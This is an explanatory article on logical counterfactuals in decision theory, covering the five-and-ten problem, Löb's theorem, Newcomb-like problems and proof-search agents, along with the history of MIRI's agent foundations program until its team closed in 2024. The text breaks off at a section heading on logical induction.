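# What Became of Research on Logical Counterfactuals as MIRI's Agent Foundations Program Ended

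## What is a logical counterfactual, and why would an agent need one?

A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would follow if a computation gave an output that it provably does not give. Suppose a deterministic program prints 5, and one could prove this from its source code. "If the program had printed 10, its owner would be richer" is then a logical counterfactual. Philosophers use the broader term "counterpossible" for any conditional that starts from an impossibility.

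Logical counterfactuals matter in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. A program that chooses among actions is a computation, and to choose well it has to compare the output it will give with outputs it will not give. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, made this comparison a central problem of its "agent foundations" program. The program looked for a mathematical account of agents that reason and act inside the world they reason about. It began to shrink around 2020 and lost its research team in 2024.

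In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe the problem in its simplest case, a deterministic decision procedure in a deterministic environment. The usual method is to work out how much utility each available action would bring and take the best. But the procedure will select exactly one action. For every other action, "the utility it would bring" refers to a world in which deterministic code does something it doesn't do, and it is unclear what else is true in such a world.

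An ordinary causal "what if" doesn't have this problem. Suppose a timer turns on a sprinkler and the sprinkler wets the grass. To work out what would happen if the sprinkler stayed off, one can use computer scientist Judea Pearl's method: draw a graph of what causes what, cut the link from the timer to the sprinkler, set the sprinkler to "off", and recompute everything downstream. The grass is then dry. This imagined world, in which the timer failed, contains no contradiction.

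A computation's code and the laws of arithmetic determine its output. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) compare a decision function to a sum. If the function outputs "cooperate" on some input, there is no possible world where it outputs "defect" on that input, just as there is none where 6288 + 1048 doesn't equal 7336.

Still, some counterpossibles seem to have good answers. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, give the example of P = NP, the hypothesis that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. If P equalled NP, the cryptography that protects the internet would fail. That conditional seems sound now, and it would still seem sound after a proof that P does not equal NP. But in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement (the principle of explosion),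 so "if P equalled NP, internet cryptography would be unbreakable" would then have the same formal standing. Soares and Fallenstein knew of no formal method for telling good counterpossibles from bad ones that was suitable for decision theory.

The standard way to evaluate an action A is to condition on it, using P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A). This fails for an agent that knows its own code and what follows from it, because the agent gives probability 0 to every action it won't take, and the formula returns 0/0. If a real machine is never quite certain what it will do, if only because cosmic rays sometimes flip bits in its hardware, the ratio is defined but can still be wrong. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost sure to take a poor action and would take the best one only if a cosmic ray hit it. Conditional on taking the best action, this agent should conclude that radiation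 has damaged it, and it should pay a good deal of money to have someone reset it. The best action therefore looks expensive because of the reset, even though the action doesn't cause the damage.

### The five-and-ten problem

The standard illustration of what goes wrong is a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, by an agent that cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, set it up with two short programs, an agent A and a universe U. Each can refer to the other's source code, by a standard programming technique called quining. In slightly condensed form:

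```
A():
    search, up to some large limit, for a proof of a sentence
        (A() = 5 → U() = x)  and  (A() = 10 → U() = y)
    where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
    if the search finds one with x > y:  return 5
    otherwise:                           return 10

U():
    return whatever A() returns
```

The agent searches, up to a set limit, for a proof that taking the $5 bill pays more than taking the $10 bill. It takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 otherwise. If the search limit is high enough, the agent always takes the $5, even though it receives whichever bill it picks and one would therefore expect the search to fail.

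The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "P is provable" in some fixed formal system, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic. Löb's theorem concerns sentences of the form □P → P, "if P is provable, then P is true". One might think that a sound system could prove this about every P, since it only expresses trust in the system's own proofs. Löb showed that the system can prove it only for those P that it can prove anyway. In symbols:

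□(□P → P) → □P

In words: if the system proves that a proof of P would make P true, then it proves P.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch and colleagues, 2022) describes this trick informally for two programs that cooperate. In general, let Ψ be the sentence "if Ψ is provable, then P". Suppose that Ψ is provable. Then the system proves both Ψ and that Ψ is provable, and from these it proves P. This gives □Ψ → □P. Combining this with the theorem's assumption, □P → P, gives □Ψ → P. This is Ψ itself, so the system has proved Ψ. Hence Ψ is provable, and P follows.

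To apply this to the five-and-ten problem, let P be the sentence "(A() = 5 → U() = 5) and (A() = 10 → U() = 0)". The derivation is as follows.

1. Suppose that P has a proof within the search limit.
2. The agent's search succeeds, because P is a sentence of the right form with x = 5 and y = 0. So A() = 5.
3. The universe returns what the agent returns, so U() = 5. The first half of P is true.
4. Since A() = 5, the statement "A() = 10" is false. A conditional with a false antecedent counts as true, so the second half of P is true as well.
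5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The argument has used only the two source codes, and the formal system can carry it out. So the system proves □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
7. The agent finds the proof and returns 5.

Every step is valid. More computing time doesn't help, because the agent finds the proof only if it searches for long enough.

The agent goes wrong in how it uses the arrow. In classical logic, "X → Y" is a material conditional, which is false only when X is true and Y is false. "If I take the 10, I get 0" is true of this agent only because it does not take the 10. "If I take the 10, I get 10" is also true of it, and much easier to prove, because it follows directly from the code of the universe. The two conditionals are consistent, and together they are equivalent to the statement that the agent doesn't take the 10, which doesn't determine whether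 it should.

The error can also make an untaken action look too good. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program whose only code is "output Low", where High is worth 3, Med 2 and Low 1. They point out that a proof search for the action with the best provable result can settle on Med, because the program provably never outputs Med and "if it outputs Med, the payoff is 3" is therefore a theorem. Material conditionals about untaken actions can make those actions look very good or very bad, depending on which proof the search finds first. The LessWrong forum's entry on *spurious counterfactuals* uses that term only for the damaging kind in the five-and-ten problem, where a low evaluation of an action is provable only because it is self-fulfilling.

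*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a post on the same forum, objects to step 2. It argues that the agent might not act on a proof of P even if one exists, since it might first find a proof that favors the $10 and stop there. This is true of an agent that acts on the first proof of either kind, but not of the program above, which stops only for proofs with x > y and returns 5 whichever of them it finds. The program avoids the objection by treating its two options differently, and Demski and Garrabrant admit to having "slightly cheated" here. An agent that treats both options alike and tries short proofs first takes the $10, because the honest proof is very short. They reply that the universe can be replaced with one that behaves identically but is harder to analyze. This makes the honest proof longer but hardly lengthens the spurious one, so the agent finds the spurious proof first. The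 agent is therefore right in the easy case by luck, because nothing in its code distinguishes a proof about what taking the $10 leads to from a proof that it will not take the $10.

Löb's theorem is about proofs of any length, but a real search has to stop. *Parametric bounded* versions of the theorem, which Andrew Critch introduced in 2019, cover searches with a length limit. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves the bounded theorem from a weaker assumption. The system must be able to confirm a proof of a given length by another proof whose length is polynomial in the first, where Critch had assumed a linear bound. The paper applies the theorem to a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma and cooperates if it finds a proof, within its limit, that its opponent cooperates. When two copies meet, each copy's hypothesis that the other cooperates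 is true only if the search succeeds. By the bounded theorem it does succeed, so both cooperate. Löb's theorem makes a self-fulfilling hypothesis true whether the result is good or bad, so the same mechanism that produces cooperation here costs the five-and-ten agent its $5.

This also explains why so many of MIRI's papers cited Löb's 1955 theorem, which outsiders used to ask about. Patrick LaVictoire wrote an introduction to the subject for such readers, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced. The short answer was that the theorem captures the basic self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, found that the trouble also affects agents that assign probabilities to mathematical statements, not only those that search for proofs. Researchers proposed repairs for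 both kinds of agent, such as forcing the agent to try every action now and then, but the repairs had problems of their own.

### Agents inside the world

People don't have this problem. When asked what would happen if they took the $5, they may give an odd answer ("I'd have to be blind"), but they still take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant care about the example because the standard tools fail on it even though every fact about the world is known and the decision is about as easy as a decision can be. They don't expect future machines to get stuck on this particular choice.

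They trace the failure to the assumption that the agent is outside its environment. Their character Alexei plays a video game, which is a function from button presses to pictures on a screen. He sits outside the game, can hold all of it in mind, and never has to reason about himself. For him, asking "what if I pressed the other button?" just means feeding the function another input. Emmy, by contrast, is an embedded agent, meaning that she is part of the world she reasons about and her own action is a fact about that world. She has no clean input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about herself and change herself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. There is only one world, in which she takes one action, so she has no function to feed other inputs into.

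The right answer to the five-and-ten problem seems obvious to readers because they start with a description of the problem and then ask which agent would do well at it. This already divides the world into an agent and a universe with a hole where the agent goes. Demski and Garrabrant say that making this division is most of the work of solving the problem. An embedded agent would have to make it while being part of the world it is dividing.

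Because an embedded agent is part of the world, other parts of the world may resemble it or contain a model of it. In a Newcomb-like problem, payoffs depend on a prediction or copy of the agent's decision procedure as well as on the agent's action.

### Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the original case in 1969. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty if she didn't. She has gone home, and nothing the agent does now can change what is in the box.

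Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by their expected value conditional on the act. Taking one box is strong evidence that the box is full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so EDT recommends taking one box.

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they would cause. In Pearl's terms, it cuts the links into the node for the physical act, sets the act, and leaves everything that is not downstream unchanged, including the contents of the box. If p is the probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is. CDT therefore recommends taking both boxes, the predictor foresees this, and the agent typically leaves with $1,000. In a sense, CDT avoids logical counterfactuals, because it supposes that the agent's body moves differently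 while every other result of the same reasoning, including the one in the predictor's model, stays the same.

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) describes a case in which EDT fails as well. Omega, a perfectly honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. Once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses $100, so CDT and EDT both refuse. The LessWrong entry on *updateless decision theory* notes that both would have favored agreeing to pay if asked before the toss.

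Updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends the policy that was best before any observation came in, so it pays Omega and takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Wei Dai (2009) formulated it in *Towards a New Decision Theory* for a program with source code S that receives an input X. The program considers what would happen if S returned Y on that input instead of Z. Every other program that calls S, or a different routine logically equivalent to S, would also receive Y. Dai treats the physical world as one of these programs, or as a weighted collection of them, and has S choose the output with the best expected result across the collection. S works out the results with what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine". In the mugging case, this subroutine has to analyze Omega's prediction code and determine how its answer varies with the answer S gives. UDT needs logical counterfactuals for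 this subroutine, which Dai left as an open problem.

Under Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT), an agent picks the best output for the function it computes. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's model computes the same function as the agent, or nearly the same one, so an imagined change in the output changes both the act and the prediction. The expected values are again $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, so an FDT agent takes one box. It also pays Omega, since it still counts the heads branch after seeing tails. Unlike EDT, FDT ignores correlations that do not run through the function. Suppose that a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, and that smoking itself is harmless. Under EDT in its simple form, the agent should not smoke, because smoking is evidence that it has the lesion. Under FDT it can smoke, because the lesion computes nothing and so does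 not depend on the function's output.

The place where FDT calls on logical counterfactuals can be marked exactly. The theory selects the action a that maximizes

E[ V | do( FDT(P, G, x) = a ) ]

Here V is the utility of the outcome, P holds the agent's probabilities, x is what it has observed, and G is a graph of what depends on what. CDT's formula is nearly the same, but its "do" acts on a physical event, while FDT's acts on the output of a mathematical function. For every action except the one the agent takes, the equation inside FDT's brackets is mathematically false. Yudkowsky and Soares first write the theory with a "true" operator, which would revise the agent's beliefs to fit any logical sentence, but they concede that nobody knows how to define it. They then assume that G comes with the problem and already shows how a change in one mathematical fact affects the others. A person can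 draw G by hand for Newcomb's problem, with one arrow from the function to the act and another from the function to the prediction. They say that how an agent could construct G in general is perhaps the theory's largest open problem, and that its main drawback relative to CDT is the lack of an account of counterpossible reasoning. There is a separate dispute over whether FDT gives the right advice.

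Yudkowsky and Soares regarded the gap as technical rather than philosophical. They observed that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. But those mathematicians don't know which of the two is the contradiction, whereas the five-and-ten agent goes wrong by proving things about its own choice. The P = NP example is better evidence for their optimism, since the judgment there seems to hold even after a proof. It suggests that people have usable intuitions about some of these cases, but those intuitions are still some way short of a rule that one could write into a program.

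### What a solution would have to provide

A theory of logical counterfactuals would first of all be a rule that takes a description of the world, including the agent, and assigns consequences to actions the agent provably does not take. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic a deterministic algorithm would break if it output something else, and what would then happen to other algorithms. An exact copy should presumably change its output too, while the value of 6288 + 1048 should presumably stay the same. It is much less clear what should happen to a rough model of the agent, or to a program that tends to agree with the agent without ever referring to it.

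The consequences also have to be sensible, but there is no independent standard to check them against, because nobody can observe what a program would have done had it been a different function. Researchers instead tested candidate rules on cases where the right answer seemed beyond dispute. For example, the $10 should look better than the $5, and a reliable prediction of an act should change along with the act. Failing such a case is good reason to doubt a rule, but a rule that passes may still fail in cases nobody has thought of.

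It must also be possible to compute the answers, or at least approximate them. MIRI's researchers were not strict about this at first. Soares and Fallenstein were willing to accept a definition that no computer could run, because they thought one should know what the best decision is before designing shortcuts to it. But they wanted an ideal that artificial systems could approximate, and a definition would not qualify if it offered no way to get closer to the right answer with more computation.

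## When and why did MIRI's agent foundations program end?

MIRI closed its agent foundations team at the end of June 2024. Public work on logical counterfactuals had slowed some years earlier, and nobody announced that it was stopping. The two endings are easy to confuse because MIRI also gave up on a different research program in 2020, which it described as a failure.

### The 2014 agenda

MIRI made technical research its main activity in 2013. A year later, its first research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), set out six topics. It listed two open problems under one of them, decision theory. The first was a "theory of counterfactuals", a method that would always find the best action available to a given agent in a given environment. The second was logical counterfactuals, which Soares and Fallenstein thought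 the general theory would need.

Soares and Fallenstein's example is an agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against a perfect copy of itself. Causal reasoning recommends defecting, even though the two are certain to do the same thing. They also asked whether the same algorithm in another programming language counts as a copy, and how to treat a program that matches the agent 98% of the time.

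Soares and Fallenstein argued for working on counterfactual reasoning on safety grounds. Existing methods, such as Pearl's, seemed good enough to support a smarter-than-human system, but a system built on them could systematically act badly even if its goals were fine. They also chose problems that few others were working on and that people couldn't safely leave to AI systems. They were optimistic about counterfactuals, and they assumed that smarter-than-human AI was probably decades away.

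### The unpublished program of 2017

MIRI (2017) told donors in a fundraising post that it was starting to explore new research directions while continuing to push on agent foundations. Soares (2018) outlined the new work in *2018 Update*. It grew out of ideas of Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, and its most ambitious part was a search for new foundations for optimization that would be transparent from the start. These were meant as an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections used to train neural networks. MIRI's staff wrote software to test their intuitions, much of it in the programming language Haskell, and recruited engineers. According to Soares, MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only by adding a rather unusual kind of mathematician.

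The purpose had not changed much. Soares called it "deconfusion", which means being able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. Soares warned that readers who weren't excited by logical inductors or functional decision theory probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either. Embedded agency also remained a major focus.

In the same post, Soares explained that MIRI would now keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. One reason was that insights into alignment might also help people build more capable AI, and it is hard to tell in advance which ones will. This worry had begun to interfere with the research. Several researchers, including Soares, reported that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet thought through and thought more freely at closed retreats. Soares also doubted that outsiders would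 get much from half-formed ideas, and wanted to spare staff the work of explaining them.

MIRI expected that having less to show would make it harder to recruit researchers, raise money and get useful criticism from people elsewhere. Soares called these drawbacks substantial but expected research to go faster overall.

Work on decision theory stayed at least partly public. MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018), which reported the secrecy policy, also listed *Embedded Agency* and several new posts on when causal and evidential decision theory agree.

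### How the public work slowed

In 2018, Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the new research to die soon. Two years later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. They felt they were moving too slowly, given how soon advanced AI might arrive. Soares didn't know whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. MIRI said in its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) that it was scaling back this work. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue parts of it.

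This verdict was about the program begun in 2017, not agent foundations. In the same post, MIRI named two pieces of agent foundations work as its most interesting public research of the year. One was Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a model of agency that doesn't take the boundary between agent and environment as given. The other was infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel had developed for reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the true one.

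Still, the choice of highlights suggests that interest was moving. Both frameworks bear on the problems that had motivated logical counterfactuals, but each changes the model of the agent instead of giving a rule for reasoning from impossible premises. When asked for the highlights of his own year, Abram Demski picked four write-ups. Only one was a result in decision theory, an argument that a bookmaker can exploit agents who follow CDT. The other three, which Demski presented as signs of a shift in perspective, concern utility functions, probability and learning norms.

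I would put the first ending here, around 2020 and the two or three years after it, but its date is necessarily vague.

MIRI kept most of its research private and warned that its public work was unrepresentative of the whole, so a thinner public record doesn't prove that people had stopped thinking about counterfactuals. But resources did shrink. In 2021 and 2022, MIRI gave agent foundations only small-scale support while its leaders looked for a better plan. MIRI's yearly spending fell from a peak of $7.7 million in 2020 to a low of $5.4 million in 2022, according to a status update by MIRI (2024).

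### The closing of the team

In 2023 MIRI began to move toward public communication and policy, and in January 2024 it published a new strategy. MIRI (2024) wrote in its April newsletter, the first since July 2022, that its staff had grown more pessimistic about anyone solving the alignment problem in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. Communication and policy were now its top priority, though MIRI said it was still supporting various technical research programs.

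MIRI announced the end of its agent foundations program on June 14, in its *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024). Garrabrant and the rest of the team would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had originally set up and sponsored the team. As AI advanced, they had become increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would yield significant results soon enough to matter. MIRI's leadership had considered giving the team a different focus, or keeping it under MIRI's legal umbrella as an independent group with its own restricted funds, but decided that it made most sense to part ways. MIRI called the team's work "stellar".

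The decision took months, and Demski (2024) recalls in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that dealing with it used up much of his research time in the first half of the year.

### Did MIRI reach a verdict on counterfactuals?

MIRI's stated reasons concern time and priorities. Soares and Fallenstein had written their agenda with decades in mind, but in the fall of 2023 the median forecast among most of MIRI's researchers was nine years until artificial general intelligence. MIRI could have stopped working on logical counterfactuals for these reasons while still thinking them just as important. It did not say in any of these statements that they were impossible to define, unnecessary, or the wrong thing to look for.

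Lack of time doesn't fully explain why the program ended, though. A commenter on the June notice pointed out that MIRI was now campaigning for a halt, and that the benefit of a halt is the extra time to do something in particular. The commenter asked why MIRI wouldn't keep sponsoring research that would be useful then. Rob Bensinger, of MIRI's staff, replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. He said its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations "in particular" to keep supporting it, although he thought it was good that the field existed.

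That is a negative judgment on the field compared with other research, and it goes further than the official notice, but it does not single out any one problem within the field. Soares and Yudkowsky had also come to believe that people should first find ways to enhance human intelligence, then leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. On that view, present-day theory would be worth less even during a long halt, regardless of how the work on counterfactuals was going.

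MIRI's later statements add little. In its December 2024 status update, MIRI said that alignment research, both at MIRI and elsewhere, had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. In 2026, after leaving MIRI's staff, Duleba wrote in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* that MIRI had never stopped doing technical alignment research but had made it a much smaller part of its work. She added that the world would eventually need a technical solution, since nobody at MIRI wanted to halt AI forever.

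### Secrecy and feedback

Demski left MIRI with a different view of secrecy from the one Soares set out in 2018. Secret research lacks the feedback that public research gets, and Demski had the impression that this slowed the work significantly. He also found it hard to see how secret results would help anyone. People at MIRI always had the idea that "something would happen" if the researchers found something good enough, but he was never clear on what. He still thinks some work should stay secret, roughly the kind that would make AI more dangerous.

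Both men were relying on their own and their colleagues' impressions. The failure of the 2017 program, the most secret part of MIRI's research, fits Demski's account, but a project that ambitious could easily have failed without the secrecy. Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the lack of progress on counterfactuals, because Demski, Garrabrant and others had published the central problems and many of the attempted solutions, and anyone could criticize them.

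### Where the researchers went

The team had not yet settled on a leader or a common agenda, according to a commenter on the June notice who was helping its members find a legal and financial home. The commenter expected an umbrella organization for individual researchers in the short term. The commenter had first drafted an open letter against the closure, arguing that such research should be ready for a time when AI could help with it. Talking with the team changed the commenter's mind, because an organization with no hope in the work seemed a poor place to do it.

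Demski began by asking for donations online. *Understanding Trust Project Update* (Demski, 2026) reports that by January 2026 he had funding for both 2025 and 2026. By then he had also mentored four people in the spring of 2025, written two papers on when an agent can trust another agent or its own later self, and started posting recordings of his research meetings. *Abram Demski*, his mentor profile for the research-training program MATS, lists his employer as AFFINE, an organization that runs seminars on alignment theory, and mentions that he now gives less priority to perfecting decision theory.

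Sam Eisenstat, another of MIRI's agent foundations researchers, wrote *Condensation*, a theory of concepts. Demski reviewed it at length in November 2025 and based most of his hopes for the coming year's research on it. *Condensation* is about how minds form abstractions, a subject fairly far from logical counterfactuals.

Kosoy continued with infra-Bayesianism and leads the CORAL laboratory. Other researchers had pursued the same approach at ALTER, an Israeli group, which reported in mid-2024 that it was splitting this work off from its other activities (ALTER, 2024).

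Demski and Kosoy were mentors at AFFINE's first seminar, a month-long event with thirty participants in 2026. In a retrospective, AFFINE's organizers say they told participants to work on ambitious theory and not to expect significant headway within the month. The organizers think AI models are becoming very good at well-specified problems, and Demski told them that with Claude 4.8 he felt able to "just keep going". They expect people to remain the bottleneck in finding the right questions to put to the models, which is largely what the search for a definition of logical counterfactuals involves.

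## Which attempts to define logical counterfactuals were made, and where did each fail?

From 2011 on, researchers at MIRI and on the forums around it used formal proofs, a graph of computations, and prices in a betting market on mathematical statements to try to work out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Each method works well in some cases, but Sam Eisenstat then found a problem, Troll Bridge, on which a wide class of agents fails, including agents designed to avoid the five-and-ten failure.

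### Proof search and the chicken rule

The five-and-ten agent takes the $5 because it can prove that it won't take the $10. Vladimir Nesov's remedy was to have the agent contradict any such proof. Before comparing its options, the agent checks whether it can prove that it won't take some action, and if it can, it takes that action at once. This is called the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe", after the contest in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses.

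Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, built the rule into a complete agent:

```
A():
    if S proves "A() ≠ a" for some action a:  return a
    for each action a:
        find a number u such that S proves "A() = a → U() = u"
        (if some action has no such u, give up)
    return the action with the highest u
```

Here S is a formal system such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The agent has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any program will ever stop. A search for a proof is a program, so the agent can use the oracle to check whether a proof exists without limiting the proof's length. Slepnev wanted to avoid such a limit because it is a "magic constant" that nothing in the problem determines.

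The rule blocks the five-and-ten failure. Suppose S proved the spurious sentence, that taking the $5 pays 5 and taking the $10 pays 0. S also proves, from the code of the universe, that taking the $10 pays 10. Both claims about the $10 can hold only if the agent doesn't take it, so S would prove that the agent doesn't take it. The agent's first line would then make it take the $10, and the spurious sentence would be false. So a proof of the sentence no longer makes the sentence true, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply. If S is sound, meaning it proves only true statements, the agent finds only proofs of the correct payoffs and takes the $10.

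Slepnev's own example is Newcomb's problem. The universe program calls A() once to fill the opaque box and again to pay out. From that code alone, S proves that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000. It can't prove any other figure for either action. If S proved that one-boxing pays $42, it would also prove that the agent doesn't one-box. The agent would then one-box, so S would have proved a falsehood. The agent therefore compares the two correct figures and takes one box. Its choice is still determined in advance, but because S can't prove what the choice is, "the best action" can be clearly defined as the action that S proves to be best, if there is one.

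The rule requires the agent to undermine its knowledge of itself. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) proved that one simple class of agents needs it. These agents know the order in which they search for proofs, so they can infer from the existence of a proof that they will find it first. For each action, the agent has an ordered list of possible payoffs and records the first one it can prove. Without the rule, if the list for the $10 starts with 0 and the list for the $5 starts with 5, the agent takes the $5.

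To guarantee the best result whatever the true payoffs are, the agent must start every list with the highest possible payoff. Any action that it provably won't take then appears to have that payoff. The agent would have to take one of these actions, so a sound system can't contain a proof that the agent won't take a given action. This is the chicken rule in another form. Benson-Tilsen still wasn't satisfied with the rule, because an agent that could edit its own code might delete it, and because it is hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities.

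Soares and Fallenstein describe a proof search that also tests the best outcomes first, and apply it to a prisoner's dilemma against an identical copy. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The agent looks for an action that provably leads to 3 and finds none, because the copy always does what the agent does. It then finds a proof that cooperating leads to 2, so it cooperates. The agent doesn't have to be told where its copy is, because it identifies the copy in the course of the proof.

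Modal UDT expresses the same search in provability logic, a small formal language with a symbol for "is provable", in which one can calculate what such agents will do. MIRI's researchers proved an optimality theorem for it. On any problem where the payoff provably depends only on which action the agent takes, modal UDT with suitable true axioms added to PA gets the best outcome that any agent could get. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* simplifies the condition by showing that a strong enough axiom about the consistency of arithmetic is enough, so nobody has to tailor axioms to each problem.

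This result is valid but narrow. It doesn't cover predictors that respond to what they can prove about the agent, since two agents can act alike while one is much harder to prove things about. It also compares modal UDT with other agents that might have been in its place, and an agent can do well in that comparison while still having absurd beliefs about the actions it doesn't take.

### Short proofs

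An agent without an oracle has to stop searching for proofs at some point, but the short proofs it finds are not necessarily the ones it should trust. A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested calling a conditional "silly" if the shortest way to prove it is to refute its antecedent or prove its consequent outright. Slepnev replied that one could rig the formal system to make some proofs longer than others, and so lead the agent back into a Löbian trap. Any guarantee of good behavior would then depend on the order in which the system lists its proofs. The approach is arbitrary because the length of a proof depends partly on the axioms and the notation, which seem to have nothing to do with what would happen if someone took a $10 bill.

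At a MIRI workshop, Garrabrant still conjectured that if "φ implies ψ" has a much shorter proof than "φ implies not-ψ", then ψ really would follow if φ were true. He deliberately left "much shorter" vague. Participants expected the conjecture to be false and looked for a counterexample, but at first couldn't find one.

Eisenstat found one, which he presents in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*:

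```
U():
    if A() = 1:  return 10 if PA is consistent, otherwise 0
    otherwise:   return 5

A():
    if PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10":  return 1
    otherwise:                          return 2
```

PA proves that action 1 would pay 0, even though it seems plain that action 1 would pay 10, since PA is consistent. In outline, suppose the agent takes action 1. The agent's code takes action 1 only if PA proves that action 1 pays 10, so PA must have proved this. PA can also check that this proof exists, so it proves that the agent takes action 1, and therefore that the payoff is 10. The payoff is 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that, so PA is inconsistent and the payoff is 0.

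PA has no proof of the opposite conclusion, because it can't prove its own consistency. Garrabrant's conjecture therefore implies that if the agent took action 1, it would get 0 and arithmetic would be inconsistent. Eisenstat defends the intuition that this is wrong by identifying a faulty step in the argument, which infers from the action that the proof search succeeded, even though the proof search causes the action. Reasoning from effect to cause is valid in logic, but it isn't what people mean when they ask what would happen if the agent took action 1.

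Limiting proofs to a maximum length n doesn't help, because the length of the bad proof grows only in proportion to log n, while every proof of the sensible answer is longer than n. Otherwise, the agent would have found one and taken action 1. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* revived the conjecture with a different measure of length, but Eisenstat refuted that version too. *Counterfactual Induction* later turned proof-length counterfactuals into a complete system of beliefs about impossible worlds. This made the answers well defined, but it required replacing probability distributions with a more general kind of assignment and didn't explain why proof length should matter.

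### Graphs of computations

Pearl's method avoids backward reasoning by cutting the links between an action and its causes. Soares and Fallenstein considered doing the same with computations. The graph then has a node for each relevant algorithm and each physical event, and its arrows represent both logical and causal dependence. FDT presupposes such a graph, and the agent chooses by setting the node for its own algorithm to each action in turn.

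In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, causal decision theory (CDT) defects because an ordinary causal graph has no link between the two players' acts. In the graph of computations, a single node for the shared algorithm has arrows to both acts. The agent gets a payoff of 2 if that node is set to "cooperate" and 1 if it is set to "defect", so it cooperates.

The method also works for imperfect copies, if somebody supplies the right graph. Suppose the opponent makes the same choice as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite choice otherwise. The opponent's choice then depends on the agent's algorithm and a random variable. Cooperating has an expected value of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, and defecting has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent should still cooperate.

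In both examples, a person drew the graph. To draw it without help, an agent would have to start from a description of the world, perhaps in terms of transistors or particles, and find the physical processes that carry out its algorithm, even if someone had scrambled the code. No general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs compute the same function, so the agent could at best recognize some of its copies. The 80% opponent is even harder to place in the graph because it isn't a copy.

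The agent would also have to leave out most of the physical detail to represent its algorithm as one node, and some of that detail may matter. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a machine that might overheat, where some actions take more computation than others. A graph without the transistors could miss the heat this extra computation produces.

The more serious difficulty is deciding which other nodes should change when the agent's does, and nobody had a rule for programs that only tend to agree with the agent. For physical events, their order in time limits which arrows are possible, and experiments can often settle the rest. Mathematical facts don't occur at any time, and no one can change one of them to see which others change. Logic also gives no reason to change one theorem and keep another fixed, since all theorems follow from the same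 axioms.

Soares and Fallenstein point out that a rule for this would make the graph unnecessary. The environment is an algorithm that contains the agent, so one could apply the rule directly to the environment and read off the utility. The graph is a good way to write down a theory of logical dependence, but it doesn't supply one. Proof search finds dependencies by itself but follows them in both directions, whereas someone has to specify the correct directions in a graph.

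### Logical induction

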